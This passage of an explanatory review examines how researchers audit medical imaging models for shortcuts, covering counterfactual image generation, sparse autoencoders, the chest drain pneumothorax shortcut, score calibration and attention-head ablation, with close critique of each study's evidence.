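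DeGrave notes that this type of generator struggles with large changes of shape, so the audit might also miss a classifier's reliance on lesion size. The dermatologists usually agreed on a cue's direction but not on how often it appeared, so the counts are only a rough guide to its importance. Repeating the audit on a classifier trained on shuffled diagnoses, as Rahman and colleagues did with their melanoma models, would show how many differences doctors report when the classifier has learned nothing about the disease.

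### Chest X-rays, one attribute at a time

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues at Google tried to avoid mixed changes by altering one attribute at a time. They used StylEx, a method from *Explaining in Style* (2021). Its image generator has many internal settings, each of which tends to control one aspect of the picture. The software raises and lowers each setting and records how the classifier's score changes. It ranks the settings by how often they shift the score by more than 0.15, and discards any that raise the score in some images and lower it in others. A panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists then examines pictures in which only one of the top settings has changed.

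The method found three attributes for a classifier that separates normal from abnormal chest X-rays with an AUROC of 0.97. An enlarged left side of the heart and a wider shadow around the main artery both made medical sense. The third attribute was the exposure of the image, which the panel suspected reflected the use of portable machines, whose exposures vary more. The paper contradicts itself about whether the classifier rated overexposed or underexposed images as more abnormal, which is a serious flaw for anyone who wants to act on the finding. A developer could settle this by changing the brightness of real X-rays.

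The team also examined a classifier that predicts whether a patient is Black, with an AUROC of 0.96. Its score rose when the bones stood out more and fell when the upper lungs looked larger or the collarbones sat higher. The collarbone result surprised the panel, because high collarbones are typical of bedside X-rays, which the panel expected to be more common among Black patients. In this dataset, however, White patients were overrepresented among bedside X-rays. The counterfactuals led the panel to this imbalance, which may explain the result, though the panel couldn't be certain.

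These attributes are probably only a small part of how such models work. Race prediction barely suffered when Gichoya and colleagues removed information about bone density, so a model can respond to bone density without depending on it. Results from DREAM, a related method for auditing how models predict demographic attributes, give a rough measure of how much such audits leave unexplained. According to an abstract on a Stanford profile page, the signals DREAM identified explained about 15% of performance in radiology and 42% in dermatology.

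Changing one setting doesn't always change only one thing in the picture. *TACE* (2024), which proposes a rival method, criticises StylEx for often altering the shape of the whole organ, a change that may not correspond to any real disease. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that some pictures looked unrealistic and that experts couldn't always describe what had changed.

Still, the method can find a shortcut that few people would think to test for. On photographs of the outer eye, a classifier for low haemoglobin gave higher scores when the generator added eyeliner. Makeup is a clue to the patient's sex and age, and low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age. The panel said developers would need to deal with this before anyone considered using the model.

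### Expert time and what happened to the models

The skin lesion audit took little of the doctors' time. Each dermatologist needed about 30 minutes for 20 pairs, so the 960 pairs (192 originals for each of five classifiers) took each dermatologist about 24 hours, or just under five hours per classifier. This excludes the initial screening for flawed pictures and grouping the descriptions. Computing took longer, between a week and a month on one graphics card for each generator.

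Access to the models may be a bigger obstacle than time. DeGrave and colleagues extracted the two phone apps' models from the apps' installation files, but the developers of several other prominent systems declined to share their models. A hospital that receives only a vendor's scores couldn't run the same audit. The method also suits developers and regulators better than doctors reading scans, because it describes a model's general behavior and was not designed to help with individual diagnoses.

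None of the three studies reports that anyone changed, restricted or withdrew a model because of its findings. Donnelly and colleagues offered a replacement for Mirai and suggested retraining on more diverse data. Lang and colleagues suggested training separate chest X-ray models for bedside and standard views. Both phone apps were still free to download when DeGrave wrote the thesis.

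## Internal features of chest X-ray models and the chest drain shortcut

In the audits with generated images, doctors had to work out from altered pictures what a model was responding to. Another approach is to examine the model's internal activity. If a developer could list what a chest X-ray model detects, from an enlarged heart to a chest drain, the list might include cues that nobody had thought to test for. Researchers have built such lists for several medical models since 2024, but it is harder to find out which of the listed features affect a model's output.

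### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single unit, meaning one of the numbers in a layer's output, may respond to several unrelated things. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual explanation, called superposition. A model may need to represent far more things than a layer has units. It can do so by giving each thing its own direction, a particular pattern across all the units, and letting the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as each image contains only a few of the things.

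Suppose a layer has two units and represents a drain as (1, 0), a pleural effusion as (0, 1) and a pacemaker as (0.6, 0.8). An X-ray that shows only a pacemaker, at strength 5, produces the activity (3, 4). Someone who read the units one at a time would think the image showed a drain and an effusion.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the pacemaker. Its encoder turns the activity vector $x$ into a score for each feature in a large dictionary and keeps only the $k$ highest scores. Its decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ from those few features:

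$$z=\text{keep}_k\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}},\qquad \text{error}=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$$

Suppose the dictionary in the example holds the three directions, with $k=1$ and both $b$ terms zero. The encoder multiplies the activity by each direction and adds up the products, which gives scores of 3 for the drain, 4 for the effusion and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 for the pacemaker. It keeps the 5 and sets the other scores to zero. The decoder multiplies the pacemaker's direction by 5 and gets (3, 4), so the error is zero. If the encoder had kept the effusion's score instead, the decoder would have produced (0, 4), with a squared error of 9.

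In practice nobody knows the directions beforehand, so training starts from random ones and adjusts them to reduce the error over many thousands of activity vectors. Some versions penalise the total activity of the features instead of keeping a fixed number. The features come without names, so people or other AI models have to work out afterwards what each one responds to.

The method assumes that the explanation with the fewest features is the right one. An X-ray with a drain at strength 3 and an effusion at strength 4 would also produce (3, 4), and the autoencoder would wrongly identify a pacemaker. Such exact coincidences are unlikely in real layers, which have hundreds or thousands of units, but a low error doesn't prove that the features are meaningful.

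In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) used 909,873 CT and MRI images to train autoencoders on the activity of two image models and of an untrained copy of one of them, with random weights. The autoencoders reproduced up to 94% of the variation in the trained models' activity and up to 92% in the untrained copy's. A clear difference appeared only when the researchers used the autoencoders' features to recognise anatomy. Features from the untrained copy reached an AUROC of 0.65 at most, while the best sets of features from the trained models kept at least 90% of the original models' AUROC of about 0.91.

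### Giving the features names

Abdulaal and colleagues built their dictionary for RAD-DINO, a vision transformer for chest X-rays, by expanding its class token into 49,152 features. To name each feature, they gave a language model the radiologists' reports on the X-rays that activated that feature most. The named features included a pacemaker with its leads, an effusion on the right side and a sideways curve of the spine. Their system, SAE-Rad, then used the names of the active features to write reports on new X-rays. It scored 37.2 out of 100 on a measure of factual accuracy, about the same as one earlier system and well below the 50.4 of MAIRA-2, the best at the time.

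Feature names taken from radiology reports can mislead people overseeing a model, because radiologists describe what is medically relevant and rarely mention a side marker or the edge of the image. A feature that responds to a side marker would probably be named after whatever disease the patients with that marker tended to have.

Renzulli and colleagues avoided this by showing a medical AI model the images themselves. The model proposed a name for each feature of MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and their reports, and then used only that name to pick out the images that activated the feature. Guessing would be right half the time. Twenty-one features passed 70% accuracy, compared with two of MedCLIP's original units, and the best feature reached 82%. About 30% of the dictionary's features were inactive. One of the 21 names describes a severe right-sided pneumothorax together with air under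 the skin and several tubes. If that name is accurate, the feature mixes the disease with its treatment, so an auditor couldn't use it to determine which of the two MedCLIP relies on.

The feature descriptions in Wesp and colleagues' study look better. An AI judge picked the correct description from five candidates for 70 of the 100 features that seemed most specific in one model, and for 83 of 100 in the other. Chance would give 20. But the descriptions concern the type of scan, the body part and the patient's characteristics. The image collection left out diseased cases, so the study can't show whether such a dictionary separates a disease from what accompanies it.

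The most complete count comes from Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*. They studied MAIRA-2, which writes the findings section of a chest X-ray report, and tried to name nearly all of the 16,384 features in their dictionary. A language model proposed each name from text alone, because the researchers doubted it could read X-rays. They then measured how well each name predicted which new samples would activate its feature. Only 288 features, or 1.8%, scored above 0.75 on F1, and 46% scored below 0.5, no better than guessing. One of the best names, for the placement or removal of chest tubes, scored 0.96. Most studies report only their best features, so the low share doesn't mean this dictionary was unusually poor.

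### Changing a feature and watching the output

A model may detect a pacemaker without using it in its diagnosis, just as it may detect a patient's hospital or race without using them. To find out whether a named feature matters, someone has to change it and see whether the diagnosis changes.

Abdulaal and colleagues trained an image generator to draw an X-ray from RAD-DINO's class token. When they raised the pacemaker feature, a pacemaker appeared in the picture, and lowering the feature removed it. The same worked for an enlarged heart. This is good evidence that the two features carry the information their names suggest, but the generator isn't a diagnostic model, so the experiment doesn't show how such a model would use them.

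Bouzid and colleagues changed features in MAIRA-2, a model that writes X-ray reports clinicians might read. They used steering, which adds a feature's direction to the model's activity while it writes. If steering worked, a developer could stop MAIRA-2 from reporting a disease it often gets wrong, or from falsely stating that a radiologist had phoned a colleague. The researchers steered features whose names described them well on 7,906 X-ray studies, and an AI judge compared the reports written with and without steering.

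Steering mostly failed. Even the best-scoring feature changed only 11.3% of the reports in the intended way and no other. Across all features, nothing changed in about 35% of cases. When the researchers increased a feature named for notifying someone by telephone, one report gained a collapsed lung at the top of the right chest and an effusion on the left, but no mention of a telephone call. Increasing the effusion feature turned "no pleural effusion" into a small effusion on the left, but it also replaced a possible infection with a probable partial collapse of the lung.

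Some of these failures may be less serious than they look. If a report already describes an effusion, increasing the effusion feature should leave it the same, and the judge counted that as no change. The dictionary may also have split one concept across several features, so changing one leaves the others in place. Among the 61 features with the best names, the researchers found seven apparent repeats, including two for atelectasis. Steering is still unsafe to use, because a developer who tried to correct one statement could introduce a false diagnosis.

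A more successful approach is to ignore the names and choose features by their effects. Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, worked with three models that write chest X-ray reports. In each layer they studied, they selected the roughly 500 features whose activity differed most between reports with many errors and reports with few. Then they switched off each feature in turn, had the model rewrite the reports for 100 X-rays, and counted the errors with an automatic grader. They kept a feature off if switching it off reduced the errors, and doubled its activity if switching it off increased them.

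On new X-rays, a combined quality score rose from 31.5 to 33.2 for one model, from 33.3 to 35.7 for another and from 25.0 to 29.2 for the third. These gains are modest, and all of them were measured automatically. The features that improved reports were largely similar across the three models, but those linked to errors were different in each, so a developer couldn't apply one model's list of harmful features to another. The repair also doesn't require anyone to understand the features, so these results provide little evidence about whether explanations help.

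Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, offer a clearer example of a tested explanation. They studied MedGemma, a Google model that answers questions about medical images and sometimes changes its answer when a doctor rephrases the question. In 158 such cases, they found a feature that followed the wording of the question. Removing its contribution undid 45% of the shift between yes and no on average and restored the original answer in 15% of cases, so the feature was a partial cause of the changes. Holding it at a fixed level reduced the number of changed answers by 31% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

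Ordinary methods did at least as well in the same study. Retraining a small part of the model lowered the rate of changed answers on one collection from 6.7% to 4.2% and slightly raised accuracy. The researchers also found what may be a worse problem with a simple test. A larger version of MedGemma was more consistent, but it gave the same answer 85% of the time when they replaced the X-ray with a plain grey picture.

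### Pneumothorax models and the chest drain

Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a drain to let the trapped air out, and the drain is easy to see on an X-ray. A model that learns to rely on the drain will do well on patients who have already been treated and badly on those who still need a diagnosis.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) measured the difference on the NIH collection, using Zech's published reproduction of a well-known convolutional network. The network's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one. When it predicted a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time for patients with a drain and 60% of the time for those without. The overall AUROC obscured the weaker performance on patients without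 a drain because 80% of the pneumothorax patients in the test set had one.

Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, found the chest drain shortcut without an explanation of the model. He looked through the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. He then labelled each pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not, and the team calculated the results for each group. This method takes a radiologist's time and depends on someone noticing the pattern.

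The researchers also tried to find the groups automatically. They used a simple program to cluster the pneumothorax images by the network's internal activity just before the final score. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in a cluster with many errors and 84% of those in a cluster with few. A radiologist comparing those clusters would probably have noticed the drains. However, the same program found no useful groups in a collection of bone X-rays.

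*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) later used a similar approach, with software that searches for groups in which a model performs badly. In those groups, the share of patients with drains differed from the average. The models were also consistently more confident when a drain was present, whether or not the patient had the disease. Neither study required naming the model's internal features.

### An AI agent that looks for suspicious features

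In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), Fel, Kowal and colleagues used the chest drain to test whether software could use a model's internal features to find and remove a shortcut. They work at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability methods.

The researchers selected 1,152 training X-rays from the CheXpert collection so that half the patients had both a pneumothorax and a drain, and half had neither. RAD-DINO turned each image into 768 numbers and stayed fixed throughout. The researchers trained only the last step, called the readout, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results.

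Training labels alone don't determine which cue such a readout uses. Suppose it had only two inputs, one for evidence of disease and one for evidence of a drain, and that every sick training patient was (1, 1) and every healthy one (0, 0). The weights (2, 0), which use only the disease, and (0, 2), which use only the drain, would both give every sick training patient a score of 2 and every healthy one a score of 0. But a sick patient without a drain, (1, 0), would score 2 with the disease weights and 0 with the drain weights.

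Fel and colleagues broke the tie by penalising reliance on the drain. If $w$ is the list of weights and $v$ is the direction in which activity changes when a drain is present, the simplest version of their penalty is:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,(w\cdot v)^2$$

The product $w\cdot v$ is how much the score changes when the activity moves one step towards "drain". In the two-number example, $v$ is (0, 1), so the penalty is 4λ for the drain weights and zero for the disease weights. The model can still detect the drain, but training penalises it for using the drain in its answer.

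To find $v$ without naming the drain in advance, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on RAD-DINO's activity, keeping 64 active at a time. They picked the 120 features that best separated patients with pneumothorax from those without. They then showed Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic, the five X-rays that most activated each feature, with the active areas highlighted. Claude described what was highlighted and scored it from 0 to 10.

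Claude scored the features under two sets of instructions. In the first, it was told that every pneumothorax patient in the training data had a drain, and was asked how clearly each feature marked a tube, drain or line. Twenty-four features scored at least 8. In the second, it was asked only whether each feature marked something that wasn't itself evidence of pneumothorax but might accompany it. This produced 38 features, 18 of which were also on the first list. The longer list included features for heart monitor leads, printed text and the image border.

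The researchers used the selected features to sort another set of 600 training X-rays into those that probably showed the suspicious cue and those that probably didn't. They used the average difference in activity between the two groups as a direction to penalise. They also tried adding several more directions, because drains vary in position and angle, and found that eight worked better than one.

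The test measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among four groups: patients with or without a pneumothorax, each with or without a drain. The readout reached 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% when trained on data in which drains and disease were unrelated. With a direction calculated from drain labels, the penalty raised accuracy most of the way from 33.3% to 56.0%. With the directions from Claude's selections, several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded 56.0%, and Claude's two lists worked about equally well.

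### How much the experiment shows

The result from the general instructions is the most interesting because it comes close to the problem of the unknown shortcut. Claude had to judge from pictures which features were suspicious, and its selections led to a readout that relied less on the drain. The researchers also went further than naming features by changing the model's training and measuring the effect on its answers.

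Claude had some help in this search, however. The general instructions never mentioned drains, but they listed medical devices and hardware among the possible false cues. The drain is also one of the best-known shortcuts in medical AI, so Claude's training data may well have included descriptions of it. And since drain and disease always coincided in the X-ray model's training data, drain features were almost certain to be among the 120 that best separated sick from healthy patients. Features for a shortcut present in only 1 X-ray in 100 might not have been included.

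The researchers used drain labels in two other steps. They chose the 600 X-rays to include 150 patients from each of the four groups, which requires knowing who had a drain. They also selected the number of directions and the other settings by worst-group accuracy on 100 separate patients with drain labels. A developer who didn't know about the drain couldn't have taken either step. The paper correctly states that no drain labels were used to calculate Claude's directions, but the procedure as a whole still depended on them.

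The test set has only 25 patients per group, so each patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 percentage points. An accuracy of 56.0% means 14 correct answers out of 25, with a 95% confidence interval from about 37% to 73%. The reported figures are averages over three training runs, but repeating the training doesn't add patients. The gap between 33.3% and 56.0% is about six patients. The researchers also compared many combinations of penalties and directions with one uncertain reference figure, so some could have exceeded it by luck. A larger test could show whether those combinations are really better, which is plausible because balancing the data for drains leaves other cues, such as monitor leads, in place.

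The reference figure of 56.0% in the worst group is barely better than the 50% expected from a coin toss. The experiment shows that the penalty can undo much of the harm from a shortcut, but the resulting model would still be unfit for use on patients. The drain labels may be part of the problem, because they came from software rather than a radiologist.

Finally, the training set was far more extreme than a normal one because Fel and colleagues removed every pneumothorax patient without a drain from the 1,152 training images. In the NIH test set, a fifth of the pneumothorax patients had no drain, and a developer could have used patients like these to correct the model. Removing them makes the task harder and favours methods that don't depend on them. But the 600 balanced X-rays included 150 sick patients without a drain and 150 healthy patients with one, and a developer who had those images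 could simply have trained on them.

### Repairs that don't inspect features

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, corrected for the same shortcut in the same collection by adjusting the model's scores. In their training data, 75% of patients with a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 25% of patients without a pneumothorax. An ordinary convolutional network scored an AUROC of 0.995 at distinguishing patients who had both a pneumothorax and a drain from patients who had neither. When only the patients without a pneumothorax had drains, its AUROC was 0.23, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the model usually ranked those patients above the ones with a pneumothorax.

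Their explanation is that the model had learned a different starting risk for each group. Among training patients with a drain, about 75% had the disease, and among those without one, about 25% did. The remedy is to convert each score to what it would have been if the disease were equally common in both groups. If $r$ is the score and $\pi$ the share of diseased patients in the group, the score adjusted to a share of 50% is:

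$$r'=\frac{r/\pi}{r/\pi+(1-r)/(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a patient with a drain scores 0.75 and a patient without one scores 0.5. The adjustment reverses their order. It gives 0.5 to the patient with the drain, whose original score was no higher than the average risk for patients with drains, and 0.75 to the patient without one, who looked riskier than others without drains.

Kina and Petersen fitted a separate adjustment for each group on validation data. The adjustments raised the AUROC on the difficult comparison from 0.23 to 0.73 and lowered it on the easy comparison from 0.995 to 0.73. They conclude that the network still contained useful information about the disease and that the problem was mainly in the last step. The adjustments also worked with large image models whose internals were left unchanged, and did better than retraining the last layer on a small balanced set.

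The adjustment also has limits. It requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain, and the program that Kina and Petersen used to detect drains had an AUROC of only 0.84 on 60 images. It changes how patients with drains rank against those without, but generally leaves the order within each group unchanged. Among patients without drains, the model therefore gets no better at telling the sick from the healthy, though a fairer threshold may catch more of the sick. Their test set, like Goodfire's, had only 100 patients. The two studies used different measures and training data, so their results can't show which repair is better.

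Müller and Berens ran a larger comparison, with patient sex as the shortcut for pleural effusion. Besides rebalancing the training images, they tested methods designed to keep information about sex out of the part of the network that predicts disease. The table shows the AUROC when they reversed the link between sex and disease, and how often a simple classifier could identify the patient's sex from that part of the network. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

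| Method | AUROC, link reversed | Sex still recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing only | 0.84 | 67% |
| Training against a second network that predicts sex | 0.64 | 69% |
| Separating disease and sex by distance correlation | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.85 | 54% |
| Separating them by mutual information | 0.85 | 52% |

Distance correlation and mutual information both measure how strongly two sets of numbers depend on each other. Rebalancing performed almost as well as the best of these methods, although the network still held a fair amount of information about sex. A developer who only wanted accurate predictions could therefore have used rebalancing alone. The internal measurements might matter if the link between sex and disease changed again, but the AUROC figures show little sign of an advantage.

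Hospitals usually record a patient's sex, so rebalancing by sex takes little work. They are less likely to have a searchable record of which X-rays show a drain, and internal features could save work by standing in for the missing labels. The saving may be small for a cue that people already know about, because one person spending half a minute per image could label 600 X-rays for drains in five hours.

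Internal features could save more work when nobody knows what to label. Claude's longer list included printed text and image borders as well as drains, and a developer could test each one by editing or cropping the X-rays. Fel and colleagues penalised the suspicious features together and did not report which ones the classifier had used.

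## An attention head that looks at text on X-rays

Researchers can also look for a cue such as printed text by examining attention heads. In October 2026, Muhumuza and Kalenzi examined the heads of vision transformers one at a time. They found a head that often attends to the corner where hospitals print text, and concluded that it is part of a real shortcut that tests of the model's output can't detect. To judge that conclusion, readers need to know how researchers show that a part of a model affects its answers.

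### How researchers find a circuit

A circuit is a set of connected parts that together perform one computation, such as recognising a zebra. In a vision transformer, the parts are the attention heads and the small networks between the layers of heads. Each part adds its output to a running total that later parts take as input, so every part is connected to the ones after it.

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, located circuits with a technique called activation patching. They ran a model on a photograph of, say, a zebra and on a copy in which software had painted over the animal. Then they went through the connections one at a time and replaced what each carried with its value from the copy. If the score for "zebra" barely fell, they left the replacement in place. The connections they couldn't replace make up the circuit. It is faithful if the model does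 almost as well when only those connections carry information from the original photograph:

$$M(\text{whole model})-M(\text{circuit})\le\varepsilon$$

Here *M* is a measure of performance, such as accuracy, and ε is the drop in performance the researchers will accept. In a standard vision transformer, circuits with fewer than 10% of the model's connections recognised their class almost perfectly.

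Repeating the search with other photographs of the same class gave a somewhat different circuit. The similarity, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either, was between 0.6 and 0.8. Two circuits of 100 connections with 80 in common would score 80/120, or 0.67. Żukowska and colleagues think the model contains several overlapping circuits that can do the same job.

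In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) tried to make the results more stable. They repeated the search on 1,000 random subsets of the example images and kept only the parts selected in more than 95% of the runs. Their usual settings for images guarantee that these parts would stay in the circuit if someone added, removed or swapped one example. On a convolutional network, their circuits reached 95% accuracy, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the whole network.

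A circuit that is more accurate than the whole network can't be a full account of what the network does. The accuracy figure also makes the circuits look better than they are, because the researchers tested each one only on images of its own class. A circuit that labelled every image a crocodile would score 100% on the crocodile images. For the class "digital watch", the discarded parts responded mostly to hands and wrists. Discarding them gives a clearer picture of how the network recognises watches, but it hides a possible shortcut that a developer would want to know about.

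The painted-over copies have a similar limitation. They keep the original background, so connections that carry only background information behave the same on both images and don't appear in the circuit. To find a circuit for text, researchers need pairs of images that differ in their text, so they must already suspect that the model uses text.

### Heads that read text in CLIP

Żukowska and colleagues made such pairs for CLIP, a type of model trained to match images with captions. Adding a large misleading word to a photograph made the model choose that word 39.1% of the time. Suppressing the text signal in the circuit lowered this to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean photographs fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Intervening on random circuits of the same size did not give this protection.

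In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) ranked CLIP's attention heads by how much of their attention fell on patches with text, then tried switching off whole heads in that order. They kept a head off only if this improved accuracy on images with misleading words, and they stopped searching once accuracy on ordinary images had dropped by a percentage point. Accuracy on the misleading images rose by up to 22 points.

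They repeated this on a CLIP model for skin lesions. Misleading text lowered its accuracy in detecting melanoma by up to 22 points, and switching off the selected heads recovered up to 19.3 points. Hospitals don't normally write false diagnoses on their images, so this tests deliberate attacks more than shortcuts. But it shows that removing text-reading heads can noticeably change a medical model's answers when the model relies on them.

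Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* that attention weights are not enough to identify such heads. If a head gives a corner patch a weight of 0.35 but the numbers it takes from that patch are close to zero, it passes on almost nothing from the corner. Even if it passes something on, later layers may ignore it. Liu and colleagues therefore examined what each head encodes and confirmed their selection by redirecting the heads' attention away from the image patches. Across five CLIP models, accuracy on images with misleading text improved by up to 46.9%. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a similar correction in research on language models. Early studies treated attention as an explanation, and critics then showed that researchers had to intervene on the heads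 to learn what they contributed.

### When ablation gives the wrong impression

Suppose two heads both detect text on an X-ray, and a later layer uses whichever signal is stronger. Switching off one head changes nothing because the other still carries the signal. Switching off a head that no later layer uses also changes nothing, so switching off one head at a time can't distinguish these cases. Switching off both text heads together would.

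*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers knocked out one attention layer in a language model, another increased its effect and partly made up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that such compensation is imperfect and usually leaves a small but noticeable change in the output.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers an explanation based on four language models. Many of the parts that seem to compensate for a removed part were already working against it. Suppose one part adds 10 to a score and a later part always subtracts 0.4 times that amount, for a net effect of 6. Removing the first part also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 6, and ablation would underestimate the 10 that the part had added.

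Ablation can also exaggerate a part's importance. Setting a head's output to zero may put the model in a state that never occurs with real images, and its answers may change for that reason alone. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes resampling ablation, which instead replaces the output with its value from another realistic input. This avoids the unnatural state but requires suitable pairs of inputs.

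### One head out of 144

Muhumuza and Kalenzi began with a vision transformer that had not learned to read X-rays. Its developers trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, according to *Vision Transformer (base-sized model)*, its documentation page on the AI model-sharing website Hugging Face. The researchers gave it 200 chest X-rays from a public COVID-19 collection, many with hospital labels or patient identifiers, and measured how each of its 144 heads spread its attention.

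On the first X-ray examined, head 10 in layer 8 gave 34.6% of its attention to a single patch in the top left corner, where the image had the text "D CLINO". The highest figure for any other head was 12.4%, and an even spread would give each patch about 0.5%.

To see how often this happened, they divided the head's average attention in the nine patches of the top left corner by its average attention in the centre of the image. The ratio exceeded 2 in 123 of the 200 X-rays, or 62%. In these images the corner patches received about 15% of the head's attention on average, compared with the 5% they would get if attention were spread evenly. That is a clear preference, but much weaker than in the first X-ray. The paper conflates the two cases when it describes a head that places 34.6% of its attention on text in 62% of images.

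The researchers sorted the images by the head's attention rather than by whether a person could see text in the corner. The head attended to high-contrast corners, which text tends to produce, but the number of edges there made no significant difference. When the researchers covered the corner with a plain grey square, the head attended to it even more, presumably because the square contrasted with its surroundings. The paper's other name for the head, "corner-contrast detector", is therefore more accurate than "annotation-reader".

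For a cleaner test, the researchers used software to paint over the corner with a texture resembling the surrounding tissue. The head's attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. In the 123 images where the head had favoured the corner, its attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 on average. In the other 77, its attention to the lungs stayed about the same. This is good evidence that something in the corner drew the head's attention. But it is evidence only about attention, and the model in this experiment made no diagnoses.

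### Other X-rays, other models and further training

The same head favoured the corner in 79% of 200 X-rays from the NIH collection. The researchers also screened two other vision transformers and found a head in each that favoured the corner, in 88% of the COVID-19 images for one model and 80% for the other. These results make it unlikely that the first head was a fluke of one model or collection. But each search picked the most extreme of many heads, so the results don't show that heads typically attend to corners.

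Muhumuza and Kalenzi then trained the original model further on X-rays to see whether the head would lose its preference. After they adjusted all 12 layers, the head favoured the corner in 62.5% of images, up from 61.5%. These included 121 of the 123 images in which it had favoured the corner before. They suggest that the training may have reinforced the shortcut because the text helps to predict disease.

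The evidence for entrenchment is weak. The increase amounts to two images, and the average ratio of corner to centre attention fell from 35.6 to 29.2. The training used only 200 images, and the paper did not show that text predicted disease in them. If the head had no influence on the diagnosis, training would be unlikely to change it much, and the result would look much the same.

### Removing the head

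The researchers ran the ablations on two chest X-ray classifiers that other people had trained. One distinguishes five diagnoses, including "no finding", and the other detects pneumonia. They switched off head 10 in layer 8 and counted how many of the 200 predictions changed. In the five-diagnosis classifier, they switched off two more heads along with head 10.

| Classifier and heads removed | All 200 images | 123 images where the head favoured the corner | Other 77 images | p |
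|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five diagnoses, one head | 5.0% | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
| Pneumonia, one head | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.435 |
| Five diagnoses, three heads | 10.0% | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |

If the head helped the classifier use text, removing it should have had a greater effect on the 123 images. It had no greater effect in any of the three tests that chance couldn't easily explain. A p-value of 0.340 means that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large about a third of the time. (The percentages for the two groups in the last row imply 21 changed predictions, not 20, but this makes no difference to the result.)

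The tests could have missed a modest effect. With one head removed, 6 predictions changed in the first group and 4 in the second. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 7 percentage points in one direction to 6 in the other. The researchers did not report how often removing heads unrelated to the corner changes a prediction, so it is hard to say whether 5% is a lot. They also did not report whether the changed predictions became more or less accurate.

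It is also unclear whether the head behaves the same way in these classifiers, because the paper doesn't report the head's attention in either one. According to its Hugging Face page, *vit-xray-pneumonia-classification*, the pneumonia classifier started from a related but different version of the photograph model. The head's position and what it attends to may have carried over, but somebody would have to check.

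### A hidden shortcut or an irrelevant head

Muhumuza and Kalenzi attribute the null results to redundancy. Removing three heads changed twice as many predictions as removing one, so the ablation had an effect, but it affected the images where the head favoured the corner no more than the rest. They infer that many other heads must also carry the text signal, and say this rules out a weak or unimportant signal.

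The painting experiment showed that the corner of the X-ray affects the head, but a head with no bearing on the diagnosis would produce the same results. The ablations tested whether the head's response to the corner affects the diagnosis, and found no sign that it does.

Removing three heads is also a poor test of redundancy. The researchers say all three carry the text signal, but they chose the other two because those heads concentrate their attention on relatively few patches. The paper gives no evidence that either attends to text. The highest weight they gave any patch was about 9%, which the researchers describe as comparable to many unfocused heads.

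Even if the researchers are right that dozens of heads carry the signal, and removing a few heads wouldn't reveal the shortcut, painting over the text would take the information away from every head at once. A classifier that relied on the text should then change its answers. The researchers had the painted-over X-rays and the classifiers, but they didn't run this ordinary test of the model's output. They also didn't test whether accuracy falls at a hospital with different text on its images. The study therefore provides no evidence that output tests can't detect the shortcut.

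Such tests have detected reliance on text before, for example when researchers swapped the lettering between COVID-19 images. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* reports another case, in classifiers that identify the view of a chest X-ray. The classifier trained on unaltered images became significantly less accurate when the researchers removed the text, while those trained on images without text performed well.

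As with hospitals, race and pacemakers, finding that a model detects a cue doesn't show that it relies on the cue. Probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read information from a model's internal activity, have the same limitation, because later layers may never use what a probe can read, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) raised this problem for traits such as race and sex, and said it was unclear how to establish that a model uses them. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes measuring whether a model's fairness changes with how strongly it encodes the trait.

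Text is an easier case than race because an investigator can remove it from an image.

### An experiment that would decide

The experiment should use a classifier that makes diagnoses, after a check that the head attends to text in that classifier. An investigator would take several thousand X-rays with text and make a copy of each with the text painted over. If $f$ is the score for a disease, $x$ the original and $x_0$ the copy, the effect of the text is:

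$$T=f(x)-f(x_0)$$

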